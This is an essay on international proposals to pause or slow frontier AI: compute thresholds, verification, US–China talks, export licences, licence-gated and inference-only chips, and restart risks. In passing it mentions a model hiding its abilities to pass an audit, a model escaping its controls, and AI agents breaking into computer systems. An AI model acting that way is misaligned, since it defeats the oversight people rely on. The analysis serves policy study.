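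One plan in the paper avoids some of this. States would impose a moratorium on the production of new AI chips instead of monitoring what people do with them. Only a few dozen advanced factories make such chips, and the factories are expensive, large and fragile, so rivals could check for themselves that production had stopped. But Barnett and colleagues expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow tenfold between 2025 and 2027 and a hundredfold by 2030, so each year of delay would leave more chips for inspectors to find.

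### The draft agreement of 2025

Six months after comparing the trajectories, the team published a treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, the "Strict Threshold". Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, but not for smaller ones.

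These limits are low. The draft would ban training at 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU AI Act adds safety duties. DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the agreement would prohibit training another model on that scale, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods keep letting developers achieve more with the same number of operations. For that reason, the draft would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or would help people evade inspection.

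To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a format commonly used for training, so 16 running at half that speed would perform 8 × 10¹⁵ a second. By a rough calculation, they would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold, above which training needs approval, and about four years to reach the strict one, above which it is banned.

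An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. Each country would also verify the other's compliance independently, because neither would trust the other or a neutral agency to do it.

The parties could change the thresholds after the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues want few countries to have a say in such changes so that the council can act quickly. Acting quickly would help the council lower a threshold after a breakthrough in training methods, and also raise one that proved needlessly strict.

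The halt as a whole would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which the team thinks might take decades. Ending it would depend on evidence rather than a date, but researchers cannot yet measure whether anyone has met this condition because they have no reliable test of an advanced model's goals. The council would have to decide what counts as proof before it could judge whether a developer's evidence was good enough.

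A country that withdrew would no longer be bound by its promises, but the coalition would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against it and, if necessary, disrupt its attempts to build superintelligence. Most countries would therefore gain little by leaving. However, the coalition's strength comes from the United States and China, so if either left, the halt would probably collapse, regardless of how far safety research had progressed.

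### A pause that follows from assessed danger

The draft agreement bans large training runs from the day it takes effect, so it imposes a halt rather than preparing for one. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten instead propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would still let developers train models above an agreed compute threshold, but only under close oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

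| | MIRI's off switch | MIRI's draft agreement | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the halt | A disaster, or a decision to act before one | The agreement's entry into force | A finding of unacceptable risk |
| Who assesses | Governments | US–China council and a technical body | Network of AI safety institutes |
| What ends it | Justified confidence that progress is safe | Ability to build superintelligence safely | By implication, a finding that the risk has become acceptable |

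The conditional treaty is easier for a government that doubts the danger to sign, because it can do so believing that the institutes will never find a reason to pause. But the treaty relies more on the assessors, who would have to detect the danger in time, and a model that hid its abilities could pass the audit. MIRI's draft bans large runs regardless of whether a particular run is dangerous, so the ban can begin without a correct assessment.

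Most existing safety institutes are parts of national governments. Staff at the American one, CAISI, might hesitate to report that the country's leading company should stop development, especially if a foreign competitor had just passed an audit. A network could reduce this pressure by having several countries' institutes test each model and publish their findings separately. Countries would then have to let foreigners examine their most valuable technology, which may be the hardest part of the treaty to negotiate.

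### Who wants the option and who wants the halt

By late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, had signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. In November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, also wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

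MIRI's team wants an international halt to AI development, but Barnett and Scher wrote in 2025 that there was not enough political will for one. Their main request was to "preserve the option" by building an off switch, meaning the ability to call a halt later. They argue that people who disagree about the risk of extinction can still support the off switch, since chip tracking and inspections would also help against terrorists and unstable arms races.

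AI companies have asked for less than an international halt. In June 2026 Anthropic called for an option to slow or pause frontier development. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for a slower pace and proposed three steps: embedded outside evaluators, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Embedding evaluators was the only step Anthropic took unilaterally. This fits its scaling policy, under which it mostly declines to stop while competitors continue. It also lets the company support an international pause in principle while training its next model.

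Someone who wants governments only to have the option of a halt can support a register of chips, incident reports and practice shutdowns while opposing a ban on research. Someone who wants the halt itself may accept those measures as a start but regard each year spent on them as a year of dangerous progress. Opponents have a reason to treat the two groups alike, because a government that has located every large cluster of chips can impose a halt far more easily. Supporters of the option would answer that governments need this ability in an emergency, whatever they think of a moratorium today.

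President Trump has opposed both. He said the United States rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reported. In November he softened his tone without accepting a pause. He told Fox News that he and Chinese leader Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026).

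### What the US–China talks produced

The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 and held a new dialogue in September 2026. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the September dialogue took place while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. After Xi's state visit that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council called it "AI". The American text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promised the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese text promised it in November.

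According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before leaving for the summit in Shenzhen that the two sides would use the dialogue to try to prevent misunderstandings and share good practice in testing advanced models. They would also try to keep human judgement in control and set up a direct line for serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The next day Trump announced that the two had agreed to "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what these would be or when officials would negotiate them. Bessent added that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military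 decision. No written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government had explained how it would work or how anyone would check it.

The exchange due by November produced a spoken understanding about weapons and a promise of further rules. Neither leader announced a shared method for testing models or a threshold for reporting incidents. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue or counted the summit as meeting the deadline.

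Even so, the incident channel could provide a warning that both governments believe, which a halt needs. For *US, China plan AI incident channel*, VOA asked several specialists what might trigger the channel's use. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closed a hospital.

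Triolo also explained why the governments might not use the channel. Each would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which incidents were serious enough to share. The federal Kill Switch Act would give American companies 15 days to report an incident, which would be too slow for this purpose. Each government would also have to reveal weaknesses in its most important technology to the rival most able to exploit them.

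The November talks set no limits on AI development. When asked how cooperation fitted with the technological race, Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead". Washington had tightened its chip restrictions days before the summit. A Chinese professor quoted in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, concluded that Washington wanted to manage the risks jointly while keeping its advantage. An agreement on those terms is unlikely to become a halt, since a halt would remove most of that advantage. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as one drawback of their proposal.

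### A hidden programme

If most countries stopped developing AI, one that cheated might overtake the rest. For this reason, MIRI's team rejects any halt that leaves out major developers. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

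How much a government could gain by cheating depends on how many chips it could hide. Suppose it concealed a hundred groups of sixteen H100s, or 1,600 chips. If slow connections between the sites did not delay training, the chips could together reach the draft's strict threshold in two weeks. That would be a serious breach, but the resulting model would have used only a quarter of the training computation that DeepSeek-R1 did. A run a hundred times larger than the threshold would take the same chips about four years. To finish it in two weeks, the government would have to hide 160,000 chips, which at up to 700 watts each would draw about 112 megawatts before cooling. Inspectors could look for that in electricity records and satellite images, and former employees might report it.

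This comparison is too reassuring for two reasons. First, if the programme found a way to train ten times more efficiently, it would need only 16,000 chips. A small team can develop such a method without a large building to photograph, so inspectors would have to interview researchers and depend on whistleblowers. Second, the programme might start with the weights of an existing frontier model. Adapting that model and running many copies to do AI research could take far less computation than training a new one.

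MIRI's draft agreement is meant to take effect before AI can automate AI research. Anthropic's November declaration about its threshold for automated research suggests that there may be little time left. MIRI's team said in 2025 that the agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today" but that later advances could weaken it. Once AI can automate the research, a halt has to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

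The team replies that the alternative to an imperfect halt is an open race, in which the rival needs to hide nothing. This is persuasive if the race is likely to end in disaster. It is much less persuasive to someone who expects engineers to keep AI under control, because the United States would be giving up its lead for a promise it cannot fully check. Inspections can narrow that disagreement by making cheating harder, but the two sides disagree mainly about how likely loss of control is.

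The coalition would have to notice the programme, agree that it was a breach and act before the programme produced something dangerous. A low threshold gives the coalition more time, because a violator would still be far from building anything dangerous when it first broke the ban. But a council that argued for a year about ambiguous evidence could use up all of that time.

### Control over the switch

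A body that can stop AI everywhere could use that power for its own benefit. Its members might ban training by others while their own armed forces continued it in secret, or approve computing for friendly companies and refuse it to critics. Enforcement would also require unusual knowledge of private activity. The measures Barnett and colleagues list include tracking where leading researchers live and work, and monitoring their computers.

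Barnett and Scher acknowledge that authoritarians could abuse an off switch, and rate the risk of lock-in under a halt as medium, the same as under light touch. They think careful design and enforcement by several countries can reduce this risk. MIRI adds that any safe path requires some coordination and therefore leaves fewer parties in control of AI. It considers the danger greatest if the halt comes after a national project, because one country would then hold both the strongest AI and the power to stop everyone else's. It considers the risk relatively low if countries build the switch together beforehand.

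A council that bans large training runs does not gain a more powerful model by doing so, and a would-be dictator who must stop training at home loses a tool that Davidson and colleagues fear he would use. Mutual inspection would also make it harder for either leading country to exempt itself, but it would require giving foreign inspectors access to military data centres, which neither government has offered.

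But the arrangement protects the United States and China from each other better than it protects anyone else. Two governments that agreed to share control could shut out the rest of the world, and neither would have an interest in exposing the other's abuse of its own citizens. Having a rival power count a government's chips does not protect a Chinese dissident or an American critic of the president from their own government.

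A larger council would represent more countries but decide more slowly. Independent courts could hear complaints from companies and researchers, and inspectors could collect only what they need, such as the number of chips at a site and the type of work the chips are doing, but not the contents of that work. These familiar protections against domestic capture are weakest where courts obey the government, which is a reason to prefer measures aimed at chips and factories over measures aimed at people.

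The voting rule also affects who benefits. If both leading countries had to consent before the council lifted the halt, the one that was behind could prolong it. If either could end the halt alone, the one that was ahead could leave as soon as it saw an advantage. Requiring both to agree lowers the risk of loss of control but makes a permanent halt more likely.

### Restarting without a jump

During a halt, factories may keep making chips and researchers may keep finding better methods. When the halt ends, developers could start using all the accumulated chips and methods at once, and AI might advance further in a few months than it otherwise would have in years. Society would then have less time to adjust than if there had been no halt.

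Suppose a halt lasts two years and the stock of chips grows tenfold in that time, as Barnett and colleagues expected for the two years after 2025. Suppose also that training methods become ten times more efficient, a figure invented for illustration. When the halt ends, developers could carry out training runs with 10 × 10 = 100 times as much effective compute as before.

The obvious remedy is to prevent the accumulation. A moratorium on chip production would remove the first factor of ten and limits on research would reduce the second, though both would make the halt more expensive and require more policing. MIRI's draft would also let some of the progress appear during the halt, because developers could keep training below the strict threshold and would show what better methods could do. Supporters can add that the jump would only take AI to roughly where it would have been anyway, with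 two more years of safety research behind it. That answers the objection that a halt achieves nothing, but not the objection to the speed of the jump.

A gradual restart would spread the jump out. The council would raise the limit in small steps, and at each step developers would have to show that they could contain and monitor the new models before anyone trained larger ones. If the council let the effective size of the largest run double every three months, developers would use up the hundredfold backlog in seven doublings, or 21 months.

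Raising the limit gradually works only if chips and methods do not keep improving during the restart. In the example, the two together improve tenfold a year, while four doublings a year raise the limit sixteenfold. If that growth continued, the gap between the limit and what developers could otherwise train would shrink by a factor of only 1.6 a year and take almost ten years to close. If governments lost patience before then and lifted the limit, the rest of the gap would close at once. The limits on chip production and research would therefore have to stay in place after the ban on training ended, and governments would have to keep counting chips until the restart was complete.

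The steps also have to account for more efficient training methods. If training has become ten times more efficient, a run of 10²⁴ operations achieves what once took 10²⁵, so a council that restored the old limit would immediately permit a tenfold jump in effective compute. To restart from the old level of capability, it would have to set the first limit at a tenth of the old one. The council would need test results from models trained with the new methods to work out the right figure, and developers would have reason to understate how good those methods were.

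Each step must also be reversible, which rules out publishing the weights of the new models during the restart. Letting a single international project go first would limit the number of models to watch. Barnett and Scher mention a joint scientific project like CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, as one possible way forward after a halt, but they largely leave the question of what follows a halt for later. It should be answered earlier, because countries may refuse to enter a halt if they cannot see how it would end or who would be allowed to restart first.

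The council would also need a rule for lowering the limit again. If a model escaped its controls after the fourth step, requiring both leading countries to agree first could delay the response until it was too late. The agreement could instead use a snapback, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did for sanctions, so that the lower limit returned automatically unless the council decided otherwise. Either country could then force the other to slow down, and a country that had fallen behind would be tempted to do so on a pretext.

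## Export licences and limits built into AI chips

Both a halt and a gradual restart depend on control over chips. A government can control chips when they are made, sold or run. Export licences control the sale. If a chip needs regular authorization to run, whoever issues the authorization keeps some control after the sale. Some researchers would go further and stop factories from making chips that can train new models, partly because this would be hard to undo.

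| Measure | To tighten | To loosen | What nobody can easily undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Refuse or revoke it | Grant it | The delivery of a chip |
| Renewable authorization | Stop renewing it, or change its terms | Renew it | The choice of key built into the chip |
| Production halt | Stop making training-capable chips | Restart production | The years without new ones |

### Reversals over the H20 and H200

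The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, to limit China's development and military use of AI. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, later designed a weaker one for China, the H20. The American and Chinese governments have since repeatedly changed their policies on the H20 and a stronger chip, the H200.

| Date | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Washington requires a licence for the H20 | Chinese supercomputers might use it |
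| July 2025 | Washington promises H20 licences | To keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology |
| January 2026 | Washington reviews H200 applications case by case | Controlled sales would strengthen American technology |
| August 2026 | Beijing admits the first H200s but limits their number | To reduce dependence on American chips |
| 16 November 2026 | Washington limits chip sales to foreign data centres that would serve Chinese companies | To restrict remote access to advanced chips |
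| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the licensed chips | None |

ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues for the first of these decisions. American controls aimed to limit China's ability to train models, but inference was becoming just as important to AI progress, so a chip that was poor at training could still matter.

None of the reasons for loosening the rules was a finding that a chip had become less dangerous. The closest was a remark by Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". By November, the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best chips.

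President Trump announced the H200 policy in December 2025, after meeting Xi. A rule issued in January ended a presumption that officials would refuse a licence. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) lists the rule's conditions. Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States. Chinese buyers had to follow export compliance procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The capacity condition may be hard to meet. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, noted in May that the H200 uses the same scarce manufacturing capacity as newer chips.

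US export licences brought few Nvidia H200 chips into China. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported negligible deliveries even though more buyers had licences. Beijing then began issuing import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent could each buy up to about 100,000 chips under their American licences but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites Reuters reports that several large Chinese companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong without Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

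A chip could reach a data centre in mainland China only if the US government licensed its export and the Chinese government licensed its import, so each government had a veto, although nobody had designed the arrangement. Nvidia then became a third party able to stop the trade. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that the company had sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips in the latest quarter and had left further sales out of its forecast.

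### What Washington cannot take back

The Commerce Department cannot retrieve a chip after delivery, even if it revokes the export licence. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. Running at half their top speed, 10,000 H200s would perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, four times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could perform 60 times as many in the same period. If Washington decided that the January rule had been a mistake, it could forbid anyone to move those chips to the mainland, but it would have no practical way to enforce the order.

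New chip production is also much easier to track than chips that companies have already sold and distributed, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Officials who refuse a licence because of a false alarm can grant it a month later, but if they approve a sale that proves dangerous, revoking the licence prevents only further sales.

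Refusing an export licence can also have permanent effects. If Chinese companies cannot buy American chips, they have more reason to buy Chinese ones, and the money helps Chinese chipmakers improve. James thinks the H200 reached China too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had already taken over the market. If he is right, Washington has lost some of its leverage, because Chinese companies can now buy elsewhere.

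Renting out chips is easier to reverse than selling them. A data centre in Malaysia that lets a Chinese company use its chips remotely can end that access at any time. The customer may already have trained a model and downloaded its weights, but it cannot keep the chips. Yet according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, the November rules also limit chip sales abroad when the buyer plans to give Chinese companies remote access. A rule requiring data centres to identify such customers and disconnect them on request would have left officials more options, but they would have had to trust foreign companies to obey it.

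### Paying for permission

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales in China in return for export licences. Sevastopulo and Acton reported the deal in a Financial Times article listed in the *‘AI hardware’ directory* on gwern.net. Critics objected that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee to consider a licence application.

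The H200 arrangement raises money through an import tariff instead. Nvidia has to bring the chips from its manufacturer in Taiwan through the United States, where the government collects a 25 per cent tariff before they go on to China. This may avoid the constitutional problem, at least in form. If the tariff had applied to the full $2.4 billion of last quarter's sales, it would have raised $600 million.

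A payment is a poor release condition, because a chip is just as useful for training a weapon-design model after Nvidia has paid. It also gives the government a reason to keep approving sales even if new evidence suggests they are dangerous. The government's defenders can reply that once officials have decided a sale is safe, taxing it does no harm and gives the public a share of the profit. Officials had promised the H20 licences a month before the payment became known, which suggests that money was not the original reason for approving them. But when the same department judges the danger and helps to raise revenue, it is hard to tell whether safety or money led to an approval.

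Lobbying, like money, could influence the holder. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before the January rule. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressured staff to speed up approvals. A senior official may have good reasons to hurry a slow office. But companies can rarely challenge an export decision in court, and a competitor or worried citizen has even less chance, so published reasons for each approval would be one of the few ways to detect favouritism.

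### Chips that need permission to run

A licence built into the chip would let officials act after delivery. In 2024 CNAS proposed a "secure, governable" chip that runs only with a valid authorization called an "operating license". According to Axios, CNAS said versions of the technology already existed but needed hardening against determined attackers.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a circuit that could check such a licence. With a service to issue the licences, the process would work like this:

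1. The chip generates a random 128-bit number.
2. Its operator sends the number to the licence issuer, with any information the issuer requires about the chip's owner, location or use.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs the number with a private key, a secret code that only the issuer holds.
4. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit.
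5. If the signature is valid, the chip runs until the licence expires. It then generates a new number, and without a new licence it stops.

The random number prevents an operator from reusing an old licence. Even if the issuer signed trillions of licences in five years, the chance that a new number would match an old one would be less than one in a trillion trillion. The design puts many independent copies of the circuit on each chip so that an attacker cannot unlock the chip by disabling one of them.

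The paper's calculations assume two licences a day for each circuit. An issuer that stopped signing would therefore shut down a chip within about 12 hours. But a 12-hour technical failure at the issuer would also shut down every chip it licensed, including those in hospitals and banks. Monthly licences would nearly remove that danger, but the issuer might then have to wait up to a month for a dangerous model to stop running.

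Authorization is easy to tighten and loosen, but changing who controls it is harder. Since the factory builds the public key into the circuit, nobody can replace the issuer without replacing the chip. If a thief copied the private key, or a government seized it, the new holder could issue licences for every chip with the matching public key. Chips made before the mechanism existed would be unaffected, so the mechanism would take years to become useful.

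### Who would hold the keys

A manufacturer, a government or an international body could hold the key to the chips' built-in limits. A manufacturer knows its chips best, but its own government could order it to cut off a foreign customer or a domestic critic. If the Commerce Department held the key, it could cut them off itself. In June, for instance, officials could have disabled the chips that ran Claude Fable 5 instead of relying on Anthropic to withdraw the model.

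One protection is to require several parties to sign. Suppose, using invented figures, that three parties each have a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to misuse a shutdown power and a 20 per cent chance of failing to agree to a shutdown in a real emergency. If they decide independently, the chances are as follows.

| Signatures needed for a shutdown | Chance of misuse | Chance of failing to act |
|---|---|---|
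| One party holds the only key | 10% | 20% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| All three | 0.1% | 48.8% |

Requiring any two of the three parties to agree makes both misuse and failure in a real emergency less likely than relying on one party. Requiring all three to agree almost eliminates misuse but fails in nearly half of real emergencies. These figures depend on the parties being independent, and three American officials whom the president can dismiss would offer little more protection than one. An American agency, a Chinese agency and a body chosen by other countries would be more independent of one another but slower to agree.

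With renewable licences, this protection can have the opposite effect. If all three parties must sign every renewal, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing. If each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing for a bad reason, the chance that at least one does so is 27 per cent. A better design would renew licences automatically unless two parties object.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees use a second processor, the guarantee processor, to check an AI chip's activity against rules stored in a tamper-resistant enclosure. A rule might limit the size of a training run or allow only approved models. The chip needs no daily permission to run, and its rules change only when the agreed parties sign an update. The United States and China could then enforce a limit on training without either being able to shut down the chips that the other's hospitals use.

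Requiring consent to every update also makes mistakes harder to correct. If engineers found that a rule blocked harmless medical research, one government could refuse to change it until it won a concession on something else. The parties could avoid some of this by giving each rule an expiry date, but a party that wanted looser rules could then wait for the existing ones to expire.

The technology is also unfinished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes counting a chip's operations in hardware as the most technically ambitious monitoring proposal. It notes that a separate guarantee processor is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure, because it sits between the AI chip and the outside world.

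### Nvidia's objection and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia rejects any mechanism for disabling chips remotely. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers and hostile states and would damage trust in American technology. He compared it to the Clipper chip, an encryption device from the 1990s that gave the US government a way to read private messages and had security flaws. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia days earlier over suspicions that its H20 chip contained such a mechanism, so the company also had a commercial reason to deny it.

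Reber's argument is strong against a single master key. The attacks of 2026 strengthen it, because an AI system that can break into well-protected networks might also steal the key or disable the issuer. The argument is weaker against designs that divide the keys among several parties and against mechanisms that only report a chip's location.

As introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require that, before exporting controlled chips, companies have a way to verify the chips' location. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if they learn that a chip has gone somewhere other than its intended destination. The bill would not itself require a switch that turns the chip off.

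One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a coded message from a trusted server. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back. The chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore, which rules out mainland China. A slow answer proves much less, because a busy network might have caused the delay.

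Location checks would make licences easier to enforce, since officials could refuse to license more chips for a customer whose earlier purchases had disappeared. But they would not stop a smuggled chip from working. To disable smuggled chips, Congress would have to accept something like the CNAS proposal and answer Nvidia's objection.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause", in which the United States, China and preferably other states would stop factories from making chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models but lack some operations needed for efficient training. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at the University of California, Berkeley, explained the plan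 to Nautilus.

During the transition, governments would register existing training-capable chips, verify that nobody used them for training, and phase them out once enough inference-only chips were available. In an article for Mint, Fithian, Holliday and a Berkeley colleague add that scientists could keep some training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where they would have to declare their research and carry it out openly.

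The plan depends on only a few companies being able to make AI chips, as does the moratorium on new chips that Barnett and colleagues describe. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, that three companies make the memory these chips need, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors. It concludes that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, but treats a halt to production as a last resort.

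Inference-only chips are less certain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates their feasibility as medium and estimates that they would take one to four years. Some chips sold for inference can train models without much extra work, so engineers would have to design new ones to be bad at training. In an extreme version that already exists, the start-up Taalas has permanently etched one small language model into a chip, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. The company says the model runs 74 times faster on this chip than on an H200. Even this chip has memory for adapters, which are small additions that adjust a model's behaviour.

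Holliday says inference-only chips would prevent recursive self-improvement by training new models. But existing models could still search for better training methods, which anyone who had kept chips capable of training could use.

### How long it could last, and at what cost

Fithian and Holliday propose a pause of about ten years. The Mint article says the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, which would be very hard to hide.

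Better training methods would make such a run easier to hide. If efficiency rose by 50% a year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,700 after ten years. If efficiency doubled each year, the run would need about 100 chips, and if it tripled, only two. The pause would probably slow these improvements, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but nobody knows by how much. Whether the pause lasts therefore depends on phasing out old chips faster than better methods reduce the number needed for a hidden run.

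*Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 paper on verifying AI restraint, finds that if the stock of chips keeps growing while both sides obey a pause, a country that then cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, even if it starts just as far behind. Stopping production of training-capable chips would also keep that advantage from growing.

The Mint article does not estimate the plan's cost. Companies could still sell and use existing models, which would preserve much of the models' economic value, and Nautilus reports that Fithian and Holliday do not expect the plan to crash the US economy. Chipmakers would lose much of their business, though they could replace part of it with inference-only chips. For comparison, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November export rules alone might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to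 The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia replied that it had enough unfilled orders to avoid any loss, but a worldwide production halt would leave it no other buyers for its training chips.

### Why make a pause hard to undo

Fithian says each country would join only if it could verify that the other was pausing too. A pause that either could end in a week would give little reassurance, because both would have reason to keep their chips and research teams ready. If the training-capable chips no longer exist, a country that changes its mind has to rebuild production first, which gives its rival time to notice. The LessWrong essay *AI Breakout Time* measures the strength of a pause by this delay, borrowing a term from the nuclear deal with Iran. According to the Mint article, policymakers may also lack the patience to sustain cooperation, and a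 physical obstacle would remain after a change of mood or government.

The same obstacle would make mistakes hard to correct. If researchers showed after two years that they could reliably control advanced AI, the world might still wait years for new training-capable chips, and for any medicines or other discoveries that new models would have produced. Meanwhile, the companies that own today's frontier models would face no new rivals, and the Mint article warns that they could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators intervened. If an approved model proved dangerous after manufacturers had etched it into millions of chips, fixing it might require replacing the chips.

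A pause could also leave the world worse off if it brings no progress on safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that faces some danger from its current model and further danger as it moves to stronger ones. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total hazard during the wait but removes 0.201 afterwards, because the developer then has more chips and spends less time with dangerous intermediate models. Without growth in chips, that benefit disappears, and a pause reduces danger only if people use the time to learn how to make AI safer. This complicates the case for stopping chip production, which would end that growth. But the result assumes that doubling the speed of development only doubles the danger at each moment. If danger rises faster than speed, a rapid restart could be worse, and limiting the stock of chips would help.

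This example uses invented numbers to compare a reversible pause with a hardwired one. An AI catastrophe does 100 units of harm. A reversible pause does 5 units of harm if the danger is not real, and has only a 40 per cent chance of preventing the catastrophe if it is, because governments may end the pause too early. A hardwired pause does 60 units of harm if the danger is not real, but has a 90 per cent chance of preventing the catastrophe if it is. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, the hardwired pause is better than the reversible one when 90*p* − 60(1 − *p*) > 40*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 52 per cent. The reversible pause is best when *p* is between 11 and 52 per cent, and having no pause is best when *p* is below 11 per cent.

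Governments could reduce the harm from a mistake by keeping some factories ready to make training-capable chips again, but this would also help a country that wanted to cheat. The scientific preserves involve the same trade-off on a smaller scale. They let researchers gather evidence about whether to end the pause, but each one keeps working chips and experienced staff in one place, where a government could seize them.

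In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose starting with a more easily adjusted limit, a cap on the computing power companies use to improve AI. The cap would move chips to serving customers and safety research. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, and independent auditors would check the figures. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress driven by AI itself, by about a year. They doubt this would be enough, so they want governments to spend the year preparing a more durable regime. Officials could loosen the cap at once if it proved unnecessary, but factories would keep making training-capable chips while it was in force.

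## Earlier measures that were meant to be temporary

Three older measures give some indication of whether officials would, in practice, loosen a cap like Larsen and Dean's when the evidence allowed and restore it if the evidence changed. Biologists suspended certain genetic experiments in 1974 and then relaxed the rules in steps until the early 1980s. Congress tried in 1976 to make national emergencies temporary, yet dozens remain in force. In 2015 the UN Security Council agreed to lift sanctions on Iran under a rule that let them return despite a veto, and in 2025 three European governments used that rule.

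The measures differ most in what happens if nobody acts.

| Measure | If nobody acts | Who can change that |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 research moratorium | It continues | Scientists, by agreeing to resume |
| US national emergency | It ends after a year | The president, by renewing it |
| Relief from UN sanctions on Iran | After a complaint, it ends within 30 days | The Security Council, if no permanent member vetoes the resolution |

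### The recombinant DNA moratorium

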